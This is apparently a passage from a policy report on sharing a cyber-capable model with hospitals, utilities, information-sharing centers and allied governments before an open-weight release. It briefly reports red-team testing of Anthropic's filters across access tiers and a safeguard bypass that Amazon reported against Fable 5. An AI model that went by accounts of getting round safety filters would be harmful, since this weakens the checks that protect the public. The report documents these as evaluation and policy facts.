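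### The hardware needed to run the weights

An operator that receives the weights also needs machines big enough to run them. The memory that the weights occupy is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly the size of Mistral Large 4, needs:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors | 192 GB processors |
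|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 525 GB | 7 | 3 |

The processor counts are minimums, because the model also needs working memory for the text it reads and writes. A server with eight 80 GB processors has 640 GB, so the 4-bit version leaves 115 GB free for working memory. The 8-bit version needs two such servers. The 4-bit version saves memory by rounding each parameter more coarsely, which may make the model somewhat less accurate. An operator can also keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, but the model then runs much more slowly, a serious drawback with only 30 days to search.

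Renting processors costs far less than buying them. At an assumed price of $3 per processor per hour, eight processors cost about $17,000 for 30 days, and 16 cost about $35,000. A large bank could easily afford this and may already own suitable machines, but the same amount could be a small utility's entire security budget for the year. Renting also creates a risk that the weights could leak from the cloud company.

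Hardware is probably an easier barrier for a small utility than staffing, since someone else could pay for the hardware. The utility would still need people who can install the model, keep it secure, direct its searches and judge whether its findings are real. This need for skilled staff is a strong argument against sending the weights to small operators. It applies particularly to open-weight models, because a closed model's developer normally runs the model itself.

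### Hosted tools and OpenAI's billion dollars

Hosted access removes the need for hardware. The largest offer of this kind is OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on September 3, 2026. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its Daybreak cyber models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. The program gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with limited security resources. It began in the US, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries.

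Infrastructure organizations have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI's $1 billion offer addresses that shortage, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products and that the company wants recipients to use it within six months. A utility therefore can't spend it on a technician's wages or a replacement controller.

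If the $1 billion in credit were divided evenly among the 50,000 small utilities Accenture cites, each would get $20,000, and nothing would be left for banks or local governments. Each share would buy a lot of scanning, but somebody has to check the findings, and the credit would be of little use to a utility with nobody free to do so. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and has paired the credit with training and hands-on help. The help includes a pilot, due to run for six months, with MS-ISAC, an information-sharing center for state and local bodies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

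After the summer's attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access to Daybreak and technical assistance. The company says teams used this help to review code and configurations, develop patches and confirm that they worked, without interrupting the water supply. If so, it is encouraging evidence that operators can repair some control systems without a shutdown. But OpenAI doesn't name the utilities or say how many flaws they fixed, and nobody independent appears to have confirmed its account.

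OpenAI also says that participants at its second meeting for utilities came from companies that together serve more than half of the US population, which suggests that large utilities were well represented. Small utilities are harder to bring to a meeting, and there are thousands more of them.

Anthropic started a smaller program for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in June 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* reports that it offers up to $15 million in credits for Anthropic's models, along with weekly training. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000, and those overseeing power, water or transit may get more. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic said it had offered models and technical support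 to more than half of US states and to large infrastructure operators. That count is the company's own and doesn't measure how many systems became safer.

A hosted model's filters can still block defensive work. In October, Anthropic divided its access for verified defenders into three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The first, Defense Access, covers investigating incidents and analyzing vulnerabilities, and infrastructure operators may qualify within a few days. The second, Red Team Access, adds simulated attacks, and approval may take a few weeks. The third, Specialized Access, is for organizations authorized to test high-risk systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant.

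Anthropic tested how much the filters interfere by running Claude Opus 5.5 through 10 simulated attack exercises, five times each. Without verified access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The results show that an operator with only Defense Access would struggle to rehearse an attack on its own network. They don't show that this tier is bad for ordinary repairs, because the exercises were meant to measure attacks. A small utility has no internal attack team that could qualify for Red Team Access, so it would have to hire a testing firm.

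Approval times matter more for open weights, because a three-week approval would use up most of a 30-day early access window. With a closed model, a grid operator that waits three weeks for approval can still use the model for the rest of the year. An open-weight developer should approve operators before the window opens.

The hosting contract also needs to cover how data is handled. US privacy law requires a hospital to have an agreement with any company that handles patient records on its behalf, and the hospital's computer logs may contain such records. Under its program, Anthropic normally has to keep customers' data so it can watch for misuse, but it plans to let eligible companies store this data in cloud systems they control. A large bank has lawyers who can negotiate these terms, but a rural hospital would need a standard contract it can sign without negotiating.

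### Security providers that serve many operators

Many operators already pay another company to watch their networks or maintain their control systems. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source* reports that infrastructure operators rely on a few providers to install patches. If these providers receive early access, one trained team can work for many customers.

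Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on October 8, 2026, offers the company's best models, on-site engineers and threat research to the firms that protect operators. The 11 founding partners include consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Dragos, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. They are to use the models to find and repair weaknesses in their customers' systems. Anthropic (2026) says that Project Glasswing found many vulnerabilities but hasn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

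Anthropic says several partners already use Claude to fix vulnerabilities, but it has given no figures. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it is unclear who will pay for the computing and how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. Anthropic concedes that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". It calls the first group of providers a way to learn what works, so the program is too new to show that the approach succeeds.

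Providers can also put a model inside tools that operators already use. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes a plan for hospitals, utilities and financial institutions to use Mythos 5 through partners' security products. OpenAI says its partners have announced more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak models. The operator then does not have to learn to use the model, and the provider can filter out false alarms before the operator sees them.

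If utilities shared a provider, the weights could leak from far fewer places. At the earlier rate of 0.5 percent each, 200 utilities that each held the weights would have a 63 percent chance of at least one leak. A single provider holding them for all 200 would have a 5 percent chance, even if it were 10 times as likely to leak as one utility.

The provider can become a single point of failure, however. In July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in Kaseya software that companies use to manage their customers' computers. They broke into fewer than 60 of Kaseya's direct customers but reached up to 1,500 businesses through them. A mistake can spread the same way. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. A provider that uses a model to write fixes quickly should install them at a few sites first, even if some operators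 still lack the fixes when the weights become public.

Providers' staffing also limits how many utilities they can help. If an engineer needs two working days at each utility to check the model's findings and change the settings, one engineer could visit 10 utilities in a month of 20 working days. Reaching all 50,000 in that month would take 5,000 engineers. Remote work and standard equipment would lower that number, but no provider could serve most small utilities during a single early access window.

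Existing aid programs are far smaller than that. On October 20, Accenture, Dragos and the training organization SANS Institute announced a foundation that will give free software, hardware, installation help and training to up to 500 small utilities, about 1 percent of those under its revenue limit. Its initial commitment of about $10 million is $20,000 per utility, little more than the estimated cost of renting eight processors for a month. The foundation is buying tools that show utilities what is on their networks, which is probably a better use of the money for most of them than renting processors.

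The White House is running a similar experiment called Project Watershed 250, which began as a six-month pilot in Texas at the end of August 2026. It gives water utilities free help from federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Google and Dragos. Officials want to use the results to decide whether to extend it to other states. An open-weight developer could work with the teams in such a program, because they will already know the utilities' equipment when an early access window opens.

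Most of this carries over to open weights. A provider could use a hosted model during the window and, after publication, run its own copy for all its customers without depending on a developer's credits. But none of these programs has had to meet a publication date. A provider that takes six months to reach its customers may be useful with a closed model but may do very little before an open one is published.

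### Fixes and services, or the model itself

The case for giving small operators fixes and services instead of models is strong. These operators can't patch the software they buy, they rarely have staff to check a model's findings, and each one that holds the weights increases the chance of a leak. A supplier can send them a patch without requiring them to check a model's findings or hold the weights.

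OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a recent case in which CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the agency confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had observed. The companies running those routers only had to install the update. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but the agency's test gives it some support.

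A small operator still has to know which updates matter. Gold Eagle, the government clearinghouse the White House announced on July 14, is meant to help by sending defenders "prioritized and actionable" information about threats and repairs (S&P Global, 2026). A utility with one part-time technician would benefit more from a message naming the two devices to disconnect this week than from an account with a powerful model.

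The objection is that small operators would then depend on other people's priorities, and Project Glasswing gave them some reason to worry. Control-system companies were annoyed at being left out of its first round, according to people quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). One said that whoever decided on early access hadn't been thinking about operational technology. At the time, Iran-backed hackers were disrupting Rockwell Automation equipment at American infrastructure sites.

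Anthropic corrected this within a few months. In June it added about 150 organizations to Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care (Aydogan, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*). Rockwell was among the partners in the October program. But an open-weight developer that made the same mistake would have no time to correct it, because attackers could download the model before the control-system companies joined.

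The June expansion also favored organizations whose software affects many people. Anthropic said that for most partners, a successful attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Favoring such partners is a sensible way to prevent the most harm, but a company whose controllers run 300 rural water systems would not meet that standard. Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems by July, so even suppliers with access had to decide which customers' problems to fix first, and old products with few users are likely to come last.

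Giving the model to small operators wouldn't solve this, however. A rural utility that found a flaw in a discontinued controller could disconnect the device or save up for a new one, but it couldn't write and safely install a patch, and the supplier might have stopped supporting the controller or gone out of business. The utility needs someone capable to search the controller for flaws and publish instructions for protecting it.

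In return for early access, a developer could require control-system suppliers to say which older products they will search for vulnerabilities, and to issue protective instructions for those they no longer patch. It could also reserve some early-access places for security providers that specialize in small utilities, and let utilities nominate the equipment they most want checked. This would give small operators some influence over the work without requiring them to run the model.

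A water utility or hospital with capable staff and its own code may still have a good claim to hosted access. The developer could ask for evidence that the applicant has used an existing model to find flaws and then fixed them. This is a better test than revenue because a small operator with one excellent engineer could pass it, and a large one that doesn't fix the flaws it finds would fail.

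## Sector information-sharing centers and the proposed AI-ISAC

Small operators mostly need patches, instructions and skilled help, and no developer could arrange these with thousands of operators individually in 30 days. Many operators already belong to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which members in one sector exchange warnings about threats. The US has more than 20 ISACs, for sectors such as water, finance, health care and electricity.

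### How an ISAC works

Operators usually join an ISAC voluntarily, and most centers charge dues that rise with the member's size. The electricity center is an exception because NERC, which writes the North American grid's reliability standards, runs it and pays for it through charges on the industry. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, was free for two decades because the federal government helped pay for it.

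Members report attacks, suspicious files and the addresses of servers that intruders used. The center's analysts check the reports, remove anything that identifies the victim, and send the result to other members. Members also talk to each other directly. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes a technical committee and special interest groups in which technology companies discuss AI threats. It also describes the National Council of ISACs, through which the centers share information with one another.

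Some of this information travels in minutes, because a firewall can load a new list of hostile addresses without anybody reading it. The MS-ISAC's real-time feeds have more than 7,500 subscribers, according to *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* by the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the MS-ISAC. Written alerts take longer, and Health-ISAC is looking into whether AI could speed them up, according to its *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*. But early access would mostly produce news of flaws, and because a feed can't install a patch, somebody at the utility has to read the alert, find the device and fix it.

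Centers mark many warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share them. Red limits a warning to the people who receive it, amber to their organization and the clients who need to know, and green to the wider community. Anyone may see a warning marked clear. The labels are only a convention, and although a center can expel a member that ignores one, it can't take the information back.

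The centers' technical skill varies widely. Some have a few analysts who collect and circulate reports, and rely on experts at member companies for deeper analysis. The MS-ISAC monitors its members' networks itself, using about 1,100 intrusion sensors and security software installed on roughly 400,000 machines, and writes its own detection rules. If a defender with early access worked out what a model's attacks look like in network traffic, the MS-ISAC could write one rule and load it onto all its sensors. A center that only circulates reports would have to ask each member to install the rule.

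### Holding the model, running it for members, or passing on fixes

A center could have any of three roles during an early access window.

| Role | What the center would do | Whom it could help in 30 days | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights | Run the model on its own machines | As many members as its analysts can serve | The weights and members' unfixed flaws |
| Run a hosted model for members | Scan members' code and settings on the developer's servers | As many members as its analysts can serve | Use of the account and members' unfixed flaws |
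| Pass on findings and fixes | Send alerts, detection rules and patch notices | Every member that acts on them | Details of particular flaws |

An information-sharing center has little reason to hold the weights before release. It doesn't write its members' software or install their patches, so it could use the weights to find flaws but not to fix them, and it could do that with less risk through a hosted model. A center may eventually want its own copy so that members' data never reaches an outside company. If the model is open-weight, the center can download it on publication day, when leaks are no longer a concern. Before then, it could prepare machines and procedures and practice on an older model.

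Running a hosted model for members would suit a center with good analysts, because its members wouldn't need to learn to use the model or judge the results. The analysts' time would limit how many members the center could serve. At two working days per member, the pace assumed earlier for security providers, 10 analysts could serve 100 members in a month, less than 2 percent of the MS-ISAC's membership. They could help more members by scanning something many of them share, such as a standard network configuration, than by working with members one at a time.

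Scanning members' systems would also make the center a target. After a month, it would have a list of their unfixed flaws, and an intruder who stole the list would not need the model to find them. The center should therefore return results quickly and delete its own copies.

A center that only passes on findings needs no access to the model, so it adds nothing to the risk of losing the weights. It can also help far more members than a center that scans their systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 analysts scan 100 members with 10 serious flaws each and raise the share fixed within the window by five percentage points. At $200,000 of expected harm per flaw, that prevents $10 million of harm. Now suppose the center instead sends its 5,618 members one alert about a product that a tenth of them use, and the alert raises the share protected before release by 20 points. That protects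 about 112 more organizations and prevents about $22 million of harm, although only part of this benefit is due to the alert, because somebody else had to find the flaw and write the patch.

A large membership makes secrecy harder, though. If each of 5,618 members had a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking an alert before the patch came out, the leak formula would give a 43 percent chance of at least one leak, compared with 1 percent for a group of 100. A leaked alert does far less damage than leaked weights, since it exposes one flaw rather than everything the model can find, but a center should still write to its full membership as if attackers were reading. It could give the technical details to a small group that needs them to build defenses, and tell everyone else which device to update or disconnect. Even that shows attackers which product to study, so the center should wait until members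 can act on the alert.

Weak liability protection also discourages candid sharing. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that the oil and gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) abolished a council that gave such talks legal protection. FDD says the council's replacement keeps the protections, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says it drops them. A separate 2015 law that shields companies that share threat data was due to expire on December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

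### How the Multi-State ISAC lost most of its members

Until 2025, the MS-ISAC would have been the obvious way to reach small governments. CISA announced a $10 million cut in March of that year, and emergency money kept the center going until federal funding stopped at the end of September (Route Fifty, *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center*, 2025). The center had begun charging for membership in June.

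On the day the funding ended, the center had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. About eight months later, Cybersecurity Dive found, it had 5,618, roughly 70 percent fewer. Only 21 states and two territories remained. Just over half of the 5,618 were local bodies whose states had paid for their membership, so one state's budget decision can add or remove hundreds of members at once. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies there lost the service.

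Money doesn't explain every departure. Kentucky left after it reviewed its own security programs and decided that membership wasn't worth the price. The center also first removed nonpaying members that used few of its services, so its practical reach probably fell by less than 70 percent. But the effect on a warning could still be large. With the membership of September 2025, the invented alert would have protected about 371 more organizations instead of 112.

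The smallest governments, those with annual budgets under $25 million, could apply for a free first year, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). At the time of Cybersecurity Dive's count, 254 of the center's 1,592 members of that size had free or discounted membership. Some towns that joined on the one-year waiver may already have had to start paying. The federally supported center for election offices also began charging fees, and two Democrats in Congress wrote that poorer communities can't afford them, according to NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026).

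It is unclear what the MS-ISAC would still provide to a town that doesn't pay. In February, an executive at the Center for Internet Security described a free program, MS-ISAC Connect, that would let any government see the data the center produces. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that organizations that leave lose access to the center's threat data. A developer could remove this uncertainty for its own release by giving findings to the MS-ISAC only if the center agrees to send the resulting instructions to every local government, including those that don't pay.

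The center judges that the cuts have done little harm to its intelligence. It had already dropped several sources, some of them federal, that supplied over 35 percent of its incoming data, because less than 2 percent of what they sent was both new and shareable. Its sensor network has shrunk only slightly. This self-assessment covers incoming data, not how many towns receive the center's alerts. The center has also cut staff and automated some of their work, which would make it harder to run a model for members.

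*Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that CISA now offers local governments grants, free tools and direct help instead. The Center for Internet Security claims that most of the threat intelligence CISA used to send local governments came from the MS-ISAC. If so, CISA can't easily replace it.

Some federal money may return. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in June to restore the funding (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). Governments can also now pay their dues from the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. But that program expired in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when state technology officials asked it to this year (SC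 Media, *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance*). The change presumably helps only governments with money left from earlier grants.

All of this applies to both open-weight and closed models, because a town that doesn't belong to an information-sharing center misses the warning either way. It matters more for open weights because the town needs the warning by a fixed date, the day the weights are released.

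### The pilot with OpenAI

On September 3, 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI, the best test so far of a center bringing a capable model to its members. Participants will include governments and infrastructure organizations of different sizes, regions and skill levels, some of them MS-ISAC members. They will use OpenAI's technology to find, confirm and prioritize flaws and to get help with repairs. The two organizations plan to publish guidance for others.

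The participants are to use the technology themselves, so the pilot only partly tests the idea of a center that runs a model for its members. The announcement doesn't say how many organizations are taking part or who will check the model's findings. Who checks them matters because 80 percent of local governments in a 2024 survey that Fox-Sowell cites had fewer than five dedicated security staff. If a county's only technician has to sort real flaws from false alarms, the pilot's results will depend mostly on how much spare time the technician has.

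Neither organization has published results. The most useful results for an early access scheme would be the staff hours spent on each confirmed flaw and the days before somebody installed a fix, both much more informative than a count of flaws found.

Even good results would apply only partly to an open-weight release, because the participants, like Project Glasswing's partners, aren't working against a model's publication date. But the methods for confirming and ranking flaws should still work with an open-weight model.

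### The proposed AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 proposed an "AI-ISAC", a center that would share information about threats to AI security across all infrastructure sectors. The plan assigned DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set it up. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

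Six months later, on February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told a technology industry conference that there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the center. He told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was moving through the government, and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The officials were trying to balance government and industry leadership. Andersen also wanted to avoid a government center that ran in parallel with industry's efforts, as CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported.

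There has been no public sign of a launch since, and other bodies have taken up related work. The White House's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, coordinates finding and fixing flaws. On November 12, the president's AI task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA had been absent from public discussion of that task force. CISA, which was describing plans for the AI-ISAC in February, may therefore have less say in whether it opens.

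A private organization already uses the name AI-ISAC. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the October 2025 launch of a center within the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a body for information-sharing groups. The center claims no mandate from the Action Plan in the announcement, and Andersen was still discussing how to design the federal center more than three months later. The private center could still be mistaken for the federal project because its address is at a NASA site and two former DHS officials spoke at its launch. A developer asked for early access by "the AI-ISAC" should find out which organization is asking, and should judge the private center by its staff, security and members, like any other applicant.

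### Whether a new center would help

The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, argues that the government doesn't need to create one for AI. AI is one of many methods attackers use, along with phishing and customized malware, and none of the others has its own ISAC. Existing centers already exchange information about AI threats, and they know how a given threat affects a hospital as opposed to a bank. The government can share any intelligence it has about AI attacks through these centers now.

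The IT-ISAC has a stake in this because a new center could compete with it for members and attention. Its point about sharing today is still hard to rebut, and a new center would need time to recruit members and earn their trust. But the IT-ISAC was responding to the 2025 plan, before Project Glasswing, and was writing about threat intelligence. An early access scheme also needs someone to receive many secret findings at once, work out which sectors use each affected product, and get instructions to all of them at about the same time.

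The best reason for a new center is to pool the work of analyzing flaws that affect several sectors. A flaw in a library like wolfSSL can affect a water controller, a medical device and a bank's network equipment, and three sector centers might each spend days working out the same problem. Engineers who can check a model's findings are also scarce. One team of 20 serving every center would probably do better than one engineer at each of 20 centers.

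The usual argument for an AI-ISAC is that AI developers see attacks that others miss. CNAS (2026) cites an attack that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring to show why AI companies and the government have to share information. This is a good argument when the model is closed. When the weights are open, the developer can't see what people do with copies on their own machines, so it has no such evidence to share. The victims have that evidence, and they report to their sector's existing center.

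Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the government to go further and declare AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge. An ISAC for AI companies would then fit the usual pattern of sectors having their own ISACs. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, quotes a former DHS official who expects some form of designation eventually but predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads.

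The National Council of ISACs could host a shared team of engineers, or an existing center with strong analysts could run one for the others, so the team wouldn't require a new membership body. The council has considered a cross-sector working group on AI, but that group would exchange advice on how centers can use AI responsibly, which is a much smaller job than running an engineering team.

A developer planning to publish weights in the next few months can't wait for any of this. It could ask several existing centers how long their last urgent alert took to reach members and how many members acted on it. Centers with analysts who can check findings could get a hosted account and start with products that many of their members use. The rest wouldn't need the model, but could agree in advance on how they will receive fixes and what they will send out.

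## Allied governments

Published weights reach every country at once, so a hospital in Oslo and one in Ohio start facing attackers who have the new model on the same day, whether or not anyone warned them. In 2026, allies mostly waited for closed models that attackers couldn't download either, so a delay left them less time to prepare but didn't immediately expose them. An ally still waiting for an open-weight model on its release date would get it no earlier than attackers.

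Attacks on allies also spread to other countries. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It reached the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. American companies therefore benefit when an ally repairs its networks before an attack.

### What an allied government can add

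Britain has the strongest claim to early access as a tester because UK AISI has a record of finding vulnerabilities in American models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists AISI among the groups that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Safeguards matter less for open weights, but AISI has also measured what open models can do in cyberattacks.

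Allied agencies also know the operators in their own countries. A Norwegian water utility is more likely to answer a call from Norway's cybersecurity agency than from an American developer it has never dealt with. The agency would know which equipment the country's utilities use and could warn them in Norwegian.

Some of the software that Americans depend on comes from allied countries. Siemens in Germany and Schneider Electric in France make controllers that run American plants, and MikroTik in Latvia makes routers that CERT Polska helped to secure. But a developer can invite Siemens without inviting the German government, so a supplier's location isn't enough reason to admit that country's government. An allied government has a stronger case if it has testers, close ties to operators, or important code that it wrote itself, such as a tax system.

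### Who could use Mythos, and when

Until June, the American and British governments were the only governments with access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. That month, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to organizations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each organization had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

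Anthropic didn't name the countries. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* repeats a list that the Financial Times got from unnamed sources. The list includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the US and Britain. The other countries are France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. The list also includes NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the payments network SWIFT. A country's place on the list doesn't prove that its government had the model, because the participants included private companies such as Samsung. The Canadian government confirmed access through its Centre for Cyber Security, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*.

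Access to later models was narrower.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The US and British governments and about 50 mostly American organizations |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organizations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| June 12 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers, after a US order barred foreign nationals |
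| June 26 | Mythos 5 | More than 100 approved US organizations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 | The public again, while Mythos 5 stayed with approved US organizations |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 | Approved US organizations |
| By September 10 | Mythos 5 | ENISA as well |

IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI did not get to test before release. British officials feared a "protectionist" shift among American developers. The government had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times.

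Later in September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let the US government test their newest models before AISI did. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that a second Anthropic model had been withheld from AISI within a month.

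AISI lost only part of its access. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's September release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models. On October 11, Butcher, citing The Telegraph, reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) that the White House had reversed its decision to block British testing. The report came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. If an open-weight developer had given defenders the weights 30 days before public release and AISI had waited 40 days for access, attackers would have had the weights for 10 days before AISI could start testing.

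The official's reason for putting America first is also weaker for open weights. Allies, like suppliers, lose preparation time with every day reserved for American agencies. AISI could also help decide whether the model needs a pre-release window at all, but only if it gets early access.

### Europe's wait and Mistral's plan

JPMorgan Chase was among the first users of Mythos Preview, while most European banks had no access. The alarm over Mythos put these banks under pressure to find flaws that AI tools could exploit. In the spring, the French company Mistral discussed its own cybersecurity model with several of them. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* reports that Mistral had helped banking customers look for flaws with AI before Mythos appeared, and now wanted a standard product that it could sell more widely. Mistral had not set a release date.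 It is unclear whether the less restricted version of Mistral Large 4, which some partners used in October, came from this plan.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told France's National Assembly that Europe needed an alternative to American models. He argued that France would fall into an "irreparable dependency" if an American company's model scanned its military's source code. He also called the discussion of Mythos "fear-mongering", because other models, including Mistral's, could already find vulnerabilities. That weakens the claim that European banks urgently needed Mythos, but Mensch had a product to sell. OpenAI had also given its cybersecurity model to the Spanish bank BBVA, so European banks had options besides Mistral.

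Still, his worry about dependence gained support about a month later, when a US order cut off every foreign user from Anthropic's two newest models overnight. Publishing the weights largely solves this problem, because the French military could then run the model on its own machines, where no foreign company can read the military's code or cut off access. But the military would still be dependent during the early access window if the developer offered only access hosted in the US. The developer could instead have a trusted host run the model on a server in France, though that host would count as another recipient.

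ENISA had to solve a similar problem before it could use Mythos. Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco on May 29 and then offered the agency access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body to get the model. The EU side first had to set up secure arrangements for using it (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The two sides also had to agree on how much access the American company would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

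The Commission confirmed on September 10 that ENISA had Mythos 5, more than 100 days after the May meeting. Export controls account for less than three weeks of that delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes it to months of argument over the nature and scope of ENISA's access, which is limited to defensive use. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that by then ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra, a week after OpenAI began releasing it. ENISA already had an earlier OpenAI model, which probably made the second agreement quicker. An open-weight developer should therefore sign terms with an allied agency months before it has a model to share. The EU is also preparing a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, that could save later developers some of the work.

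The EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them. In the spring, a Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got Mythos, if needed, once enforcement powers took effect in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic was at the time declining a meeting with members of the European Parliament, citing short notice. The act's powers help the EU check a developer's compliance, but they don't entitle a defender such as a Belgian bank to use a model before release. Developers are also reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it regulates them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense research institute RUSI. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is an easier partner because it doesn't enforce the act.

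RUSI expects exclusion from early access to push other countries toward building their own models and relying more on open weights, including Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. An American open-weight developer that wants allies to choose its model has a commercial reason to share the weights with them early. It also gives up less by sharing than Anthropic would, because it plans to publish the weights anyway.

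### What the June export controls required

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut the models off for every customer to make sure it complied. The Department acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

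The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* says such letters are common for semiconductor exports to China but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to S&P Global, the head of the department's export bureau told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

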